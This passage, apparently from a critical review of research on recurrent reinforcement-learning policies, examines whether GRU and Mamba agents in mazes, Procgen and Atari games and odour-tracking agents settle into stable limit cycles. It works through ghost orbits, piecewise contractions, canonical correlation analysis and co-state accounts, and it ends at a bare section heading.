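One unit is enough to produce a ghost orbit. Let

h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + 0.1o(t))

and suppose that the agent moves right when h is positive and left when h is negative. We record an agent that always moves right, and its observations happen to alternate between 1 and −1. When we replay them, a unit that starts well above zero alternates between about 0.964 and 0.950, and a unit that starts well below zero alternates between about −0.950 and −0.964. Both orbits are stable and close exactly. The second is a ghost, because an agent in that state would have moved left.

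An orbit that passes the filter is more than a driven cycle, as long as the environment is deterministic and the agent always takes its most probable action. To see this, put the agent at the start of the level with the first hidden state of the orbit. It takes the recorded action, so the environment returns the recorded observation, which produces the next hidden state of the orbit. The same thing happens at every step up to the goal. The reset then returns the environment to its start, the hidden state is back at its first value, and the episode repeats. (The measured orbits close only to within about 10⁻⁵, but this makes no difference if a nearby exact orbit produces the same actions.)

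An orbit that is stable under replay is also stable in the live system, because the actions are discrete. At each step the best action scores higher than the second best by some margin, so a small enough disturbance to the hidden state leaves every action unchanged. The observations then stay the same too, and the disturbance dies out as it does under replay. This argument would not apply to a walking robot, because its torques vary continuously and even the smallest disturbance would affect its body.

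The filter is therefore the best evidence in the study that closed-loop cycles exist, but its guarantee depends on how the agent chooses its actions. During training, the policies sample each action from a probability distribution. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of a different action, a 20-step episode repeats exactly only about 82 per cent of the time, so the cycle describes the agent's usual behaviour but is not an exact orbit.

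### What the ghost orbits do and do not rule out

Li and colleagues cite the large number of ghost orbits as evidence that the valid cycles are learned structures and not trivial results of resetting. This is partly right, because a reset alone cannot make a network produce the right actions, and a network that produces them has learned something about the task.

But the recording came from a trained agent. If that agent was already repeating the episode, its own orbit will pass the filter, provided the orbit is stable and one of the 100,000 starting states leads to it. Finding that orbit only confirms what the recording already contained. The test is more informative when the agent performed the episode only once, because a valid orbit then shows that the agent could have repeated the episode indefinitely.

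Li and colleagues also report that random networks have no valid cycles. This was almost certain in advance, because a random network would have to produce the same actions as the trained agent. With four possible moves and a 20-step route, there are 4²⁰, or about a trillion, possible sequences. The result shows that a random network hasn't learned the maze, but it could still have many stable cycles that lead to other actions.

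The number of ghost orbits may partly depend on how the starting states were sampled. Li and colleagues draw each entry of the starting state from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, so about 32 per cent of the entries lie outside −1 to 1. A GRU that starts from zero never leaves this range. With 256 units, a typical starting state has about 81 entries with values the agent could not reach, and if the update gates are nearly closed to new information, these entries take a long time to return to the range. Starting from states that agents visit in other mazes would show how many ghost orbits matter in practice.

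### More orbits than the theorem allows

Li and colleagues present their theorem as proof that a periodically driven policy has one cycle that attracts every starting state. But when they probed the GRU, they found a great many stable orbits under a single observation sequence, so this network cannot contract over the whole range of states they sampled.

The theorem itself gives one orbit for each contracting region, not one for the whole network. The one-unit example has two contracting regions, one around each orbit. Within them, a small disturbance shrinks to between about 14 and 20 per cent of its size in one step. At the zero boundary it doubles, so states on either side move apart.

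In *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks*, Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues (2020) define the echo index as the number of stable responses that a network has to one input sequence. A network that contracts everywhere has an index of 1, and the one-unit example has an index of 2 for the alternating input. The index can change with the input, so a policy may have one stable response to the observations from one level and several to those from another.

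A network can benefit from having several responses to the same inputs. In an example from Ceni and colleagues, a network that keeps a running total modulo N needs N such responses, one for each possible starting value. If a maze agent has an echo index of 1, its state eventually depends only on its recent observations. With a higher index, it could remember which way to turn at a junction even if the view there is ambiguous. Some ghost orbits might therefore be memories that are useful in other mazes, driven here by observations from the wrong maze.

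It is also possible that many of the orbits are not separate attractors. If the hidden state drifts very slowly in some direction, two trajectories can pass the closure test while still moving towards the same orbit. Running the replay for 10,000 steps instead of 1,000 would help to tell these cases apart, because only trajectories converging on the same orbit would move closer together.

A standard Mamba policy allows a cleaner check of the probe. Under a repeating observation sequence, the effect of its starting state dies out, by the same layer-by-layer argument that shows it settles under constant input. The probe should therefore find exactly one orbit for each recording, and any others would indicate incomplete convergence.

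### From repeated observations to repeated behaviour

The theorem assumes a periodic input, but while the agent is acting, its input is periodic only if its behaviour is. Li and colleagues take the input from a "converged closed-loop behavioral regime", which assumes that the agent's behaviour has already settled. The theorem then shows that the agent's memory settles too, but not why the agent stops changing its route.

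One can study that question by looking at the hidden state once per episode, just after each reset. Let R(h) be the hidden state at the next reset if the agent starts the level with h and chooses its own actions. The environment always starts from s₀, so h alone determines the episode. An agent that repeats one episode is at a fixed point of R, and an agent that rotates through k different episodes is on a k-step cycle of R.

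Unlike the stroboscopic map, R has jumps between pieces of the state space, though it is a contraction on each piece. When two hidden states lead to the same actions, they receive the same observations, and a contracting network brings them closer together. If their actions differ, they receive different observations and can end up far apart, even if they started close together.

For example, suppose a maze has two routes and the memory is a single number. Each episode halves the number, and the left route then adds 1. If the agent goes left whenever h is below some threshold c, then

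R(h) = 0.5h + 1 if h < c, and R(h) = 0.5h otherwise

If the agent always took the same route, its memory would converge to 2 (left) or 0 (right). But with c = 1, the agent goes right when its memory is near 2 and left when it is near 0, so it can't keep to either route. It ends up alternating between them, with h at 2/3 before each left turn and 4/3 before each right turn. With c = 0.6, it ends up repeating a five-episode cycle: left, right, left, right, right. In both cases, the agent never settles into repeating a single episode, even though the network contracts and the environment resets exactly.

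If we reverse the rule, so that the agent goes left when h is at least 1, both routes become stable cycles. An agent that starts with h = 1.2 always goes left, and one that starts with h = 0.8 always goes right. A contracting network can thus have several closed-loop cycles, although it has only one response to each observation sequence.

Mathematicians call maps like R piecewise contractions. Gaivão and Pires (2024) explain in *Multi-dimensional piecewise contractions are asymptotically periodic* that such a map can have many attracting cycles. It can also have attractors that are disconnected sets of infinitely many points, on which the motion never repeats, but these are exceptional. If no trajectory on the attractor meets a jump, every trajectory converges to one of finitely many periodic orbits. Gaivão and Pires prove that in a family of maps made of linear pieces with flat boundaries,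 this convergence occurs for almost every position of the boundaries, except from starting states that land exactly on a boundary.

This supplies much of what the original argument lacks. A time limit on episodes leaves a finite number of possible action sequences, so R has a finite number of pieces. If the network contracts under every observation and the agent always takes its most probable action, we should expect its behaviour to become periodic in most cases, although the period may be several episodes long. This is still not a proof for real policies, because a GRU's update is not linear, the boundaries between its actions are generally curved, and the probe suggests that at least one trained GRU does not contract everywhere.

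### Negative eigenvalues along the orbit

Li and colleagues offer separate evidence that their trained networks contract. They took 50 successive hidden states from a GRU maze agent that was repeating its route. At each state they linearised the equation

h′ = tanh(Wh + b) − h

and found that every eigenvalue had a negative real part. They conclude that the whole orbit lies in a contracting region.

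The equation leaves out the observations, even though inputs can change the stability of a tanh network, as the constant input of 3 did for the one-unit network. It also describes a vanilla network without gates, but the agent was a GRU.

The stability test also doesn't match the agent's dynamics, because a negative real part indicates stability in continuous time and the agent moves in discrete steps. For example, the one-unit network h(t+1) = tanh(−2h(t)) has an unstable fixed point at zero, but the corresponding eigenvalue is −2 − 1 = −3, which passes the test.

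Even with the right equation and criterion, eigenvalues at separate points would not be enough to show that an orbit is stable. The two matrices in the section on limit cycles are each stable alone but together make the orbit unstable. Their eigenvalues are 0.5, and subtracting 1 gives −0.5 at both steps, so that unstable orbit would pass this test at every point. The theorem also requires contraction throughout a region around the orbit, but the 50 states all lie on the orbit itself.

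A valid stability calculation would find the Floquet multipliers of the real GRU, with the real observations, over one full cycle. Li and colleagues' paired runs and disturbance tests address stability more directly, so their cycles are probably stable, but the eigenvalue plots add little evidence for this.

### Closed-loop cycles that depend on resets

The evidence supports closed-loop cycles, in which the agent's actions during live play produce the observations that keep its memory on the orbit. The filter checks this condition explicitly. Li and colleagues call such a cycle "self-sustaining", by which they mean a loop that includes the environment. Readers who know the term from work on oscillators may instead take it to mean that the network can keep the rhythm going without a changing input.

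During the replay, the same orbit is a driven cycle because the recording sets its timing. None of the experiments froze the observations mid-episode, so none shows an internal cycle. The Mamba agents cannot have an internal cycle if they use the standard real-valued form of the architecture.

Another comparison suggests that the loops get their shape from the environment. Li and colleagues trained different architectures on the same game, and their loops on the same level looked similar. A standard Mamba cannot cycle on its own, so if a GRU's loop has much the same shape, an internal rhythm isn't needed to explain it. However, the comparison is visual, and a GRU with an internal rhythm could still synchronize with the repeating observations.

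The resets set the cycle's period, but the agent influences when they occur. If it needs 20 steps to reach the goal, the cycle lasts 20 steps. If we disturb the hidden state once and the agent takes a three-step detour, every later reset comes three steps late, even after the hidden state has fully recovered, because no external clock restores the old schedule. If a fixed time limit ended every episode instead, that limit would set the period, and the cycle would be partly driven.

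Moving the agent to a different starting cell after each episode would test the role of resets. The agent would still need its memory of the maze, but its observations would no longer repeat regularly. If resets produce the simple loop, the loop should disappear while the agent continues to find the goal. Li and colleagues limit their claim to episodic tasks and suggest that policies in continuing tasks might settle at fixed points or on chaotic attractors.

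### The comparison with memoryless policies

Li and colleagues suggest that the cycles may explain why recurrent policies generalise better and are more robust than policies without memory. Their experiments don't measure this advantage. The controls are untrained recurrent networks, so the comparison can show the effect of training but not of memory.

Memory probably helps in the mazes, because so many places look the same. Its benefit is less clear in the Procgen games. Cobbe and colleagues designed the standard environments to need very little memory, so that researchers could study other difficulties separately. Repeating each level makes memory more useful, because the agent can remember where it found the goal, but measuring how much this helps would require a comparison with a memoryless policy in the same trials.

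Tests that disturb the hidden state also don't fairly compare the robustness of recurrent and memoryless policies, because a memoryless policy has no hidden state to disturb and passes automatically. A fair comparison needs a disturbance that affects both, such as a forced wrong move or noise in the image. Researchers made such a comparison with simulated quadrupeds, and the memoryless controller was the most robust of the controllers trained without pushes.

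Even if recurrent policies outperformed memoryless ones, that would not show that cycles were the cause, since the two differ in many other ways. A more direct test would be to compare recurrent agents on unseen levels and measure whether those whose memory settles onto a cycle faster also find the goal more reliably. Every agent would have to be trained on the same number of levels, because Cobbe and colleagues found that agents strongly overfit to small training sets and sometimes needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance.

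## Maze and Procgen agents: what the position of a cycle encodes

Different mazes and game levels produce cycles in different parts of the hidden state space. Li and colleagues report that similar routes produce cycles that lie close together. To test this, they had to express each route and each cycle as a fixed-length list of numbers.

### Turning routes and cycles into points

Routes vary in their number of steps, so Li and colleagues convert each one into a picture of fixed size. They lay a grid, for example 21×21 pixels, over the maze. Each point on the route gives a pixel at distance r the value

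I(r) = β + (α − β)(R − r)/R if r < R, and 0 otherwise

where α is the value on the route itself, β the value at the edge and R the radius at which the field stops. If several points reach the same pixel, it takes the largest value. The result is a bright ridge along the route that fades with distance, which Li and colleagues call a behavioural potential field.

The distance between two routes is the Euclidean distance between their fields, the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels. Li and colleagues checked this measure on made-up routes that share a start and an end. A route with a small detour was 2.32 from the reference route, and one with a large detour was 4.67 from it.

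The field does not record the order of the steps. A route has the same field whether the agent walks it from left to right or from right to left, although the two directions require opposite actions.

The analysis uses each cycle's centroid, which is the average hidden state over one period. For each setting, 20,000 pairs of routes and cycles were collected, and only cycles that produce the recorded actions were kept.

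### Canonical correlations and distances

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of hidden units and a weighted sum of pixels that correlate as strongly as possible. If x is a centroid and y is the field of the same route, CCA finds

ρ = max over u, v of corr(u·x, v·y)

where u and v are the two lists of weights. It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The result is a list of correlations in descending order.

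For example, suppose four routes cover every combination of length L and direction D, each coded as 1 or −1. Let two hidden units have average values L + D and L − D. Each unit correlates with length at only 0.71, but half their sum equals L and half their difference equals D. CCA therefore gives two correlations of 1.

A second method correlates the distances between all pairs of routes with the distances between the corresponding centroids. In the example, every distance between centroids is √2 times the distance between the routes, so the correlation is 1. If the units averaged 10L and D instead, CCA would still find two correlations of 1, because scale doesn't affect it. The distance correlation would fall to 0.50, because direction would hardly affect the distances between centroids.

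In the trained agents, the first ten canonical correlations all exceeded 0.7 for both GRUs and Mambas, in mazes and in Procgen games. Chance cannot explain values this high. With 20,000 samples of unrelated random numbers, the largest correlation would be about 0.3 even for 441 pixels and 512 hidden units. Li and colleagues also used PCA to reduce both sets before applying CCA, which lowers the correlation expected by chance. The details of the field also matter little. For a GRU maze agent, the leading correlations stayed above 0.85 in all 12 combinations of four radii and three distance measures.

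The distance correlations varied more:

| Agent | Distance correlation | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba, maze | 0.95 | 91% |
| Mamba, Jumper | 0.85 | 72% |
| GRU, Jumper | 0.75 | 56% |

The last column is the square of the correlation. In the GRU that played Jumper, nearly half the variation in distance between centroids is therefore not linearly related to the distance between routes. Li and colleagues describe these as distances between the centroids themselves, but their figure labels the matrices with the letters they use for the CCA projections. If they measured the distances after projection, part of the match would come from CCA, which selects directions that agree.

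### What a centroid leaves out

A cycle's centroid gives its location but not its shape, size or speed. Two circles with the same center have the same centroid even if one is five times as wide or takes twice as many steps. One can also average the hidden states of an episode in which they never repeat, so the correlations do not depend on there being a cycle.

Li and colleagues say that the agent's memory encodes both which cycle it is on and how far along that cycle it is (its phase). The centroids can support only the first claim, because each cycle has a single centroid, which can't show phase. In one caption, they say that the colours show phase, but in the main text they use the same kind of colouring for the orientation of the route.

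Some of the match between centroids and routes could come directly from the observations. The halving unit, h(t+1) = 0.5h(t) + u(t), is an example. Over one period of its orbit, h(t+1) and h(t) have the same average. If we write h̄ and ū for the average state and input, then

h̄ = 0.5h̄ + ū, so h̄ = 2ū

With an input that alternates between 1 and 0, the centroid is 1, halfway between the two states 2/3 and 4/3. For many linear units with recurrent weights W and input weights V, the same calculation gives

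h̄ = (I − W)⁻¹Vō

where I is the identity matrix and ō is the average observation. The centroid is then just a linear transformation of the average observation, whether or not anyone has trained the network. Since CCA ignores such transformations, it would find any linear relationship between routes and average observations that the weights preserve.

This argument explains only part of the maze result. A maze observation covers nine cells, so if each cell is one number, the average observation has at most nine dimensions and a linear network could not produce ten high correlations. An untrained GRU might, because it is nonlinear and its average state can also depend on the order of the observations. In Jumper, each image contains 12,288 numbers, so the average image alone could supply ten dimensions.

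### The control and a stronger alternative

Li and colleagues ran a control for the maze agent. For each step of a recorded route, they drew a random vector and adjusted it until the readout chose the recorded action. They built 10,000 pseudo-cycles this way and applied CCA to their centroids. The correlations collapsed after three dimensions, while the trained GRU's correlations stayed above 0.7 for ten dimensions with the same number of samples.

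Li and colleagues suggest that the three dimensions reflect position and action. A simpler explanation, though an inference, is that the maze has four actions. If m₁ to m₄ are the average random vectors for the four actions, and p₁ to p₄ are the proportions of steps on which the agent takes them, the centroid of a pseudo-cycle is roughly

p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + p₃m₃ + p₄m₄

plus noise. The proportions add up to 1, so only three of them can vary freely.

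The control therefore shows that the trained agent's centroids contain more than the mix of moves, but not that training put the extra information there. Li and colleagues describe the control as an untrained recurrent network, but their procedure uses only the readout. The random vectors don't depend on observations or on the previous vector.

In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) trained GRUs to predict reward in two tasks previously given to mice, in which an odour usually precedes a reward. A linear readout of the trained networks explained 61 and 67 per cent of the variance in the correct beliefs about the task's hidden state, but a readout of the same networks before training already explained 38 and 41 per cent. With a suitable scale of random initial weights, networks with untrained recurrent weights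 supported accurate readouts of both beliefs and expected reward.

How the state changed over time was a better sign of training. Correct beliefs depend on an odour for longer than on a reward, and the state of every trained network showed the same difference. The best random network took about 200 steps to settle after either event, while correct beliefs settled within about 15 steps of an odour.

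A stronger control for the maze and Procgen agents would feed the recorded observations repeatedly to untrained networks of the same architecture until their hidden states settled, then apply CCA to the resulting centroids. For networks that never settled, the hidden states could be averaged over many periods. The test should cover several scales of initial weights and include the average observation alone as a baseline. Only the amount by which the trained agents exceed these baselines would be evidence of learned structure.

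Li and colleagues suggest that a shared task gives the hidden states of different networks a similar geometry, and that this might explain why animals that perform the same movements have similar neural dynamics. If untrained networks had the same geometry, shared observations alone could explain the similarity among the artificial agents.

Testing the shape of a cycle requires a different measure. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* uses dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which fits a matrix A to each network that predicts the next state from the current one. The distance between networks X and Y is

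d = min over C of ‖A_X − C A_Y C⁻¹‖

where C ranges over rotations and reflections. A circle that takes 20 steps and one that takes 40 are about 0.22 apart by this measure, even if their centroids coincide. Two circles of different sizes but equal speed have a distance of zero, so DSA would have to supplement the centroids, not replace them.

InputDSA, the related method that separates a network's own dynamics from its response to input, would suit the comparison with untrained networks. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) applies it to reservoir networks, whose recurrent weights stay fixed, in reinforcement-learning tasks. These networks receive the previous action and reward as input, along with the observation.

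### Injecting a stored state

Li and colleagues tested whether the agent uses the aligned dimensions by changing its hidden state along them, since correlations alone cannot establish this. They took a hidden state h* from a settled cycle of a GRU maze agent trained with evolution strategies and expressed it in the coordinates found by CCA. They replaced some of the coordinates with random numbers, converted the result back into a hidden state, and started the agent from there. They measured how many steps the agent needed to settle on its best route.

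| Starting memory | Most common time to settle |
|---|---|
| Zero | About 250 steps |
| Full stored state | About 50 steps |
| Top CCA dimensions kept, the rest random | About 50 steps |
| Top CCA dimensions random, the rest kept | About 250 steps |

This is good evidence that the top dimensions contain information the agent uses to find its route quickly. But it comes from one architecture, one training method and one task, and Li and colleagues do not say how many dimensions they kept.

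The experiment does not show whether the stored state describes the route or just switches the agent from exploring to following a familiar strategy. Injecting a state from a different maze would help to distinguish these possibilities. If the agent settled just as fast, the injected state could not be supplying a map of the current maze.

Randomising the top dimensions may also do more damage simply because they account for more of the hidden state's variation. A fair comparison would randomise the same number of other dimensions with similar variance. To test the map itself, one could move the injected state a short way towards another route's cycle and see whether the agent's path changes accordingly. Li and colleagues suggest that agents adapt by moving smoothly through this space, but they analysed only settled cycles.

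An agent can benefit from a transplanted memory even if that memory never settled on a cycle. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), Wijmans, Savva and colleagues trained blind LSTM agents, which sensed only their own movement, to reach a given point in simulated houses. The agents reached the goal in about 95 per cent of trials in unfamiliar houses, but almost always failed without memory.

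After an agent had walked from start to goal once, Wijmans and colleagues transferred its memory to a second agent. The second agent did far better than without the transplant, both on the same trip and in the opposite direction. It also skipped detours that the first agent had made. Since the first agent made the trip only once, its memory could not have settled on a cycle of repeated episodes. The speed-up in the maze experiment is therefore evidence that the memory is useful, but not that cycles play a special role.

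### Hidden states as beliefs

The usual account treats the hidden state as an approximate belief about the environment's state. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

where the sum runs over the previous states s. For example, suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to be in either of two corridors. If it sees a wall that is visible with probability 0.9 from the first corridor and 0.3 from the second, its belief in the first rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 0.75. The best action depends on the past only through this belief, so an agent that stores the belief can forget everything else.

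Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, tested whether the hidden states of trained networks encode beliefs. They trained several architectures, including GRUs and LSTMs, to predict future reward in T-shaped mazes and a mountain-hiking task. They then estimated the mutual information between hidden states and beliefs, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. During training, it rose for beliefs about variables that affect the best action and fell for beliefs about irrelevant ones. Architectures that reached higher mutual information also tended to earn more reward.

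So trained networks seem to store only selected parts of the complete belief, and small networks may need even less. In the odour task, the complete belief has 25 dimensions, but Hennig and colleagues found that networks with only two units could predict reward accurately.

### Hidden states as value gradients

Leeftink and colleagues consider the value gradient the part of the belief worth storing. In optimal control, where the agent minimises a cost, this is called the co-state λ, the gradient of the lowest possible remaining cost with respect to the environment's state.

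Suppose an agent controls the velocity u of a point at position x, and incurs a penalty of ½x² + ½u² per unit of time. The lowest possible remaining penalty is ½x², and the co-state λ is its derivative with respect to x, so λ = x. At x = 2, moving 0.01 further from the origin adds about 0.02 to the remaining penalty. The best action is u = −λ, so the co-state alone is enough to choose it.

Along an optimal path, the co-state λ follows an equation that is linear in λ apart from an added term. Mamba's recurrence has the same form. Leeftink and colleagues prove that such a network can reproduce the co-state exactly, up to a fixed linear transformation, if the observations reveal the whole state and the weights and starting state meet certain conditions. GRUs and LSTMs lack this form because their gates depend on the hidden state.

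To test whether trained policies do this, they used the FitzHugh–Nagumo model of a nerve cell, which oscillates if left alone. The agent had to bring it to rest while observing only one of its two variables. They calculated 500 optimal trajectories and their co-states numerically, then tried to predict the co-states with a linear readout from the hidden states of trained policies. A linear readout from the environment's exact state would explain only 87.0 per cent of the variance, because the co-state is not a linear function of the state here. The table shows averages over ten training runs.

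| Recurrent layer | Trained on reward alone | Trained with co-state targets |
|---|---|---|
| S6 (used in Mamba) | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| minGRU | 88.5% | 91.5% |
| GRU | 87.0% | 95.0% |
| Linear recurrent unit | 86.5% | 86.7% |
| minLSTM | 86.4% | 92.0% |
| LSTM | 72.7% | 93.2% |

When trained on reward alone, only S6 clearly exceeded the baseline, which is what a record of the state would allow. Each policy has its own baseline because policies visit different states. The second column shows results with an added training target that pushes the hidden state to predict an estimate of the co-state. The added target helped most in the GRU and LSTM, the two layers outside the class, so the training objective mattered more than the architecture.

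The extra target also raised rewards in a simulated running task without velocity readings and in two humanoid walking tasks. This makes it a useful training method, but the higher rewards are not evidence that ordinary policies store co-states. Even the S6 result may have another explanation, because a hidden state containing any suitable nonlinear functions of the environment's state could exceed the baseline. An untrained network would be a useful comparison here too.

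The two accounts are compatible, and Leeftink and colleagues call them "nested rather than opposed". In their theory, the hidden state for a linear system with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs is Px̂, where x̂ is the best estimate of the environment's state and P is a fixed matrix. If P is invertible, anything that can be linearly decoded from x̂ can be decoded equally well from Px̂, and vice versa, so linear decoding cannot distinguish the two.

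### Telling the accounts apart on a periodic task

None of these studies compared the accounts on a task that requires periodic behaviour, and the FitzHugh–Nagumo task rewards the agent for stopping an oscillation, so what follows is inference.

Both accounts are consistent with a cycle. Once a maze agent has nothing left to learn about the maze, its correct belief repeats each time it repeats the same route. The value of each position repeats too, provided that the number of episodes left doesn't matter. Because positions in a maze are discrete, differences in value between neighbouring cells take the place of the gradient.

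Decoding from a single cycle would not distinguish between them. A 20-step cycle has only 20 hidden states, and if these are linearly independent, a linear readout can match any sequence of 20 numbers exactly. A useful test has to compare several cycles or push the agent off its usual cycle.

One could change the costs without changing the best behaviour. If both costs double in the example with the moving point, the co-state doubles to 2x but the best action is still −x. A walking agent could learn under both versions of the costs, with a cue indicating which applies. The same network has to learn both, since separate networks could scale their hidden states differently. If the hidden state were a fixed linear function of the co-state, the loop should double in size when the costs double, even though the gait and the belief about the body stay the same. Remembering the cue might shift the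 loop but would not require it to grow.

Another test would use two mazes with the same shortest route and the same views along it, but different walls in a distant dead end that the agent saw while exploring. A complete belief would preserve this difference, even though the agent no longer needs it to choose its actions and the route's field is the same in both mazes. A standard Mamba's cycles in the two mazes would eventually become identical, because its starting state loses all influence under repeating observations. A GRU's cycles could remain different, because it can have several stable responses to the same observations. If they did, their positions would encode something about the maze beyond the route.

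## Tasks with irregular input: odour tracking and Atari games

In odour tracking, a changing wind carries the odour to the agent in irregular bursts, so the agent's observations don't repeat regularly as they do with a steady stride or a regular reset. Most Atari games also lack a regular rhythm, and many have moving opponents, as Bossfight and Bigfish do. The two main studies of recurrent agents in these settings, both from before 2025, describe loops in the agents' memory but did not test whether the loops attract nearby states.

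### Following an odour to its source

In *Emergent behaviour and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking odour plumes*, Singh, van Breugel and colleagues (2023) trained agents to find the source of an odour in a simulated two-dimensional wind. The source releases puffs at random times, and the puffs spread out and wander sideways as they travel downwind. At each step, the agent receives the odour concentration at its location and the two components of the wind velocity relative to its heading. It then chooses how sharply to turn and how fast to move forwards. Even inside the plume, the agent often detects no odour because there are gaps between the puffs.

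An earlier version, *Emergent behavior and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking turbulent plumes* (Singh, van Breugel and colleagues, 2021), describes the training in more detail. Each agent has a vanilla recurrent network of 64 tanh units, which feeds one small network that chooses actions and another that predicts future reward. The researchers trained the agents with PPO, using a large reward for reaching the source, a small one for getting closer, and penalties for taking too long or straying too far. Episodes last at most 300 steps (12 seconds), and the wind changes direction several times during training episodes. The researchers trained 14 networks from different initial weights and analysed the five that found the source most often, so their findings may not apply to less successful agents.

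The researchers sorted the agents' movements into three behaviours according to how long ago the agent had last smelled the odour, and chose the cutoff times by eye.

| Behaviour | Time since last odour | Movement | Hidden state in the plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Under 0.5 seconds | Straight flight, or weaving in and out of the plume's edge | Funnel |
| Recovering | About 0.5 seconds | Large, irregular, usually crosswind | No clear shape |
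| Lost | Typically over 1 second | Spiralling or swinging from side to side, often with a slow drift | Loop |

After the wind changed direction, the tracking agents flew along the plume's centreline, at an angle to the current wind. The recurrent agents outperformed feedforward networks that received the last 2 to 12 observations, especially when the wind kept changing.

### Short memories and missing fixed points

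The first five to eight principal components accounted for 90 per cent of the variance in the hidden state. The hidden state encoded the agent's heading, the time since it last encountered the odour, and running averages of odour concentration and odour encounters. The best-fitting averages covered about 0.3 seconds for concentration and 1.9 seconds for encounters.

To measure how long the network's memory lasts, Singh and colleagues calculated the Jacobian at every step of six episodes, with the input set to zero, and converted its stable eigenvalues into time constants. In the agent they show, the five longest time constants averaged 56.5, 13.0, 7.7, 6.8 and 5.8 steps, or about 2.3 seconds for the longest and about half a second or less for the others. They conclude that the task mostly needs short memories. But the calculation leaves out unstable eigenvalues, and eigenvalues at separate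 states do not determine how a disturbance develops over many steps.

They found no fixed points, and they argue that fixed-point methods do not suit the structures they saw. However, each of these networks must have at least one fixed point under any constant input. The update is continuous and maps the set of states with entries from −1 to 1 into itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some state unchanged. The fixed points may be unstable or far from the states that the agents visit.

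All five agents had a recurrent weight matrix with a real eigenvalue above 1. Such an eigenvalue does not by itself produce a cycle, since a single tanh unit with a recurrent weight of 2 settles without oscillating.

### The loop in a lost agent

Singh and colleagues describe the hidden state of a lost agent as having a "quasiperiodic limit-cycle structure". Strictly, motion can't be both, because a limit cycle repeats exactly and quasiperiodic motion never does. The phrase may mean that the motion is nearly periodic.

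The evidence for the loop is visual. The main example is one unsuccessful episode projected onto its own first two principal components, and four of the five agents had similar structures. The researchers did not test whether all 64 units return to their earlier values, or whether the state returns to the loop after a disturbance, so the loop seen in the projection may or may not be an attractor.

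The agent's own turning could produce this pattern. If a lost agent turns 18 degrees at every step, the wind direction relative to its heading goes through a full circle every 20 steps. A contracting network would follow this input around a 20-step loop, which would be a closed-loop cycle.

Such a cycle is also compatible with the slow drift. In the simulation, the wind is the same everywhere, so a lost agent's observations depend on its heading but not on its position. Its heading and hidden state can therefore repeat exactly while the agent moves a little further in the same direction with each cycle. We can treat the heading and hidden state as a joint system without the position.

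One could look for an internal cycle by holding the wind reading constant while the agent is lost. One could test the closed-loop cycle by disturbing the hidden state while letting the wind reading change as the agent turns. Both tests should use longer episodes, because a lost agent has at most about 11 seconds left before the episode ends. In four of the five agents, the hidden state also took longer to reach the lost pattern after leaving the plume than to reach the tracking pattern after entering it.

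### Later work on odour search

More recent studies have focused on behaviour. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of a Flow-Assisted Casting Strategy for Olfactory Navigation*, trained recurrent agents to find an odour source in the wake of a cylinder. They varied the length of the recorded segments used for training, which limits how far back the network can learn to remember. In one setting, agents trained on 5-step segments found the source in 0.2 per cent of trials, compared with 84.7 per cent for 10-step segments. Success rates peaked at about 10 steps and declined slowly with longer segments.

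To explain the peak, Zhao and colleagues used a model in which an agent that loses the odour searches an ever-wider sector. The model predicts no progress below a minimum memory of N steps and the highest speed at N·e^(1/γ) steps, where γ describes how quickly the agent's uncertainty grows with distance. They estimated N = 6 from their simulations and found that γ = 2 fitted the harder searches well. These values give a best memory of 9.9 steps. The agreement is weaker evidence for the model than it appears, because N was estimated from the same data.

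Agents with short memories and agents with long memories both zigzagged, so zigzagging alone does not show that a search is effective. If their hidden states turn out to loop, the loop may be a driven cycle caused partly by the flow, because a cylinder can shed vortices from alternate sides at regular intervals.

The agents in *Smart strategies to navigate turbulent odor plumes reorienting to local wind* (2026) have a much simpler memory, which holds only the time since the last odour detection. This time increases until the next detection resets it, so the memory cannot cycle without input. Comparing such agents with recurrent ones on the same plumes could show whether a memory that cycles helps the search.

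### Turning a policy into a finite-state machine

The review *Olfactory search* (2024) covers recurrent networks alongside finite-state controllers, whose memory is always in one of a fixed number of states. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) developed a way to turn a trained recurrent policy into such a controller and applied it to six Atari games.

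For these games, the policy is a convolutional network followed by a GRU with 32 units. Koul and colleagues run the policy, with some random actions for variety, and record the GRU's hidden states and the image features it receives. They train one autoencoder on the hidden states and another on the features. Each autoencoder compresses a vector into a code whose entries are each −1, 0 or 1, then reconstructs the vector from the code.

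Next, they insert both autoencoders into the policy. At every step, the GRU receives reconstructions of the features and of its own previous state. The code therefore contains all the information the GRU carries from one step to the next. If reconstruction errors lower the score, they fine-tune the new network to match the original's action probabilities.

Finally, they run the quantised network and record the codes that occur. Each distinct hidden-state code becomes a state of the machine, each distinct feature code becomes an observation symbol, and they tabulate the transitions between states. A standard algorithm then merges states to make the machine as small as possible. The result is a Moore machine, in which each state has a fixed action. The table gives results for codes with 64 entries for the hidden state and 100 for the features.

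| Game | Original score | Score after insertion | Score after fine-tuning | States before and after merging | Observation symbols before and after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 380, 4 | 374, 12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | Not needed | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | Not needed | 49, 33 | 1, 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94 | 100 | 1,173, 13 | 1,167, 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 32 | 423 | 1,898, 8 | 1,874, 30 |
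| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 520 | 1,335 | 1,495, 8 | 1,502, 29 |

Merging did not change any scores, but quantising lowered two. In Breakout, the quantised policy did not press the fire button after clearing the first board, a rare moment that the autoencoders reconstructed poorly.

### The loop in Bowling

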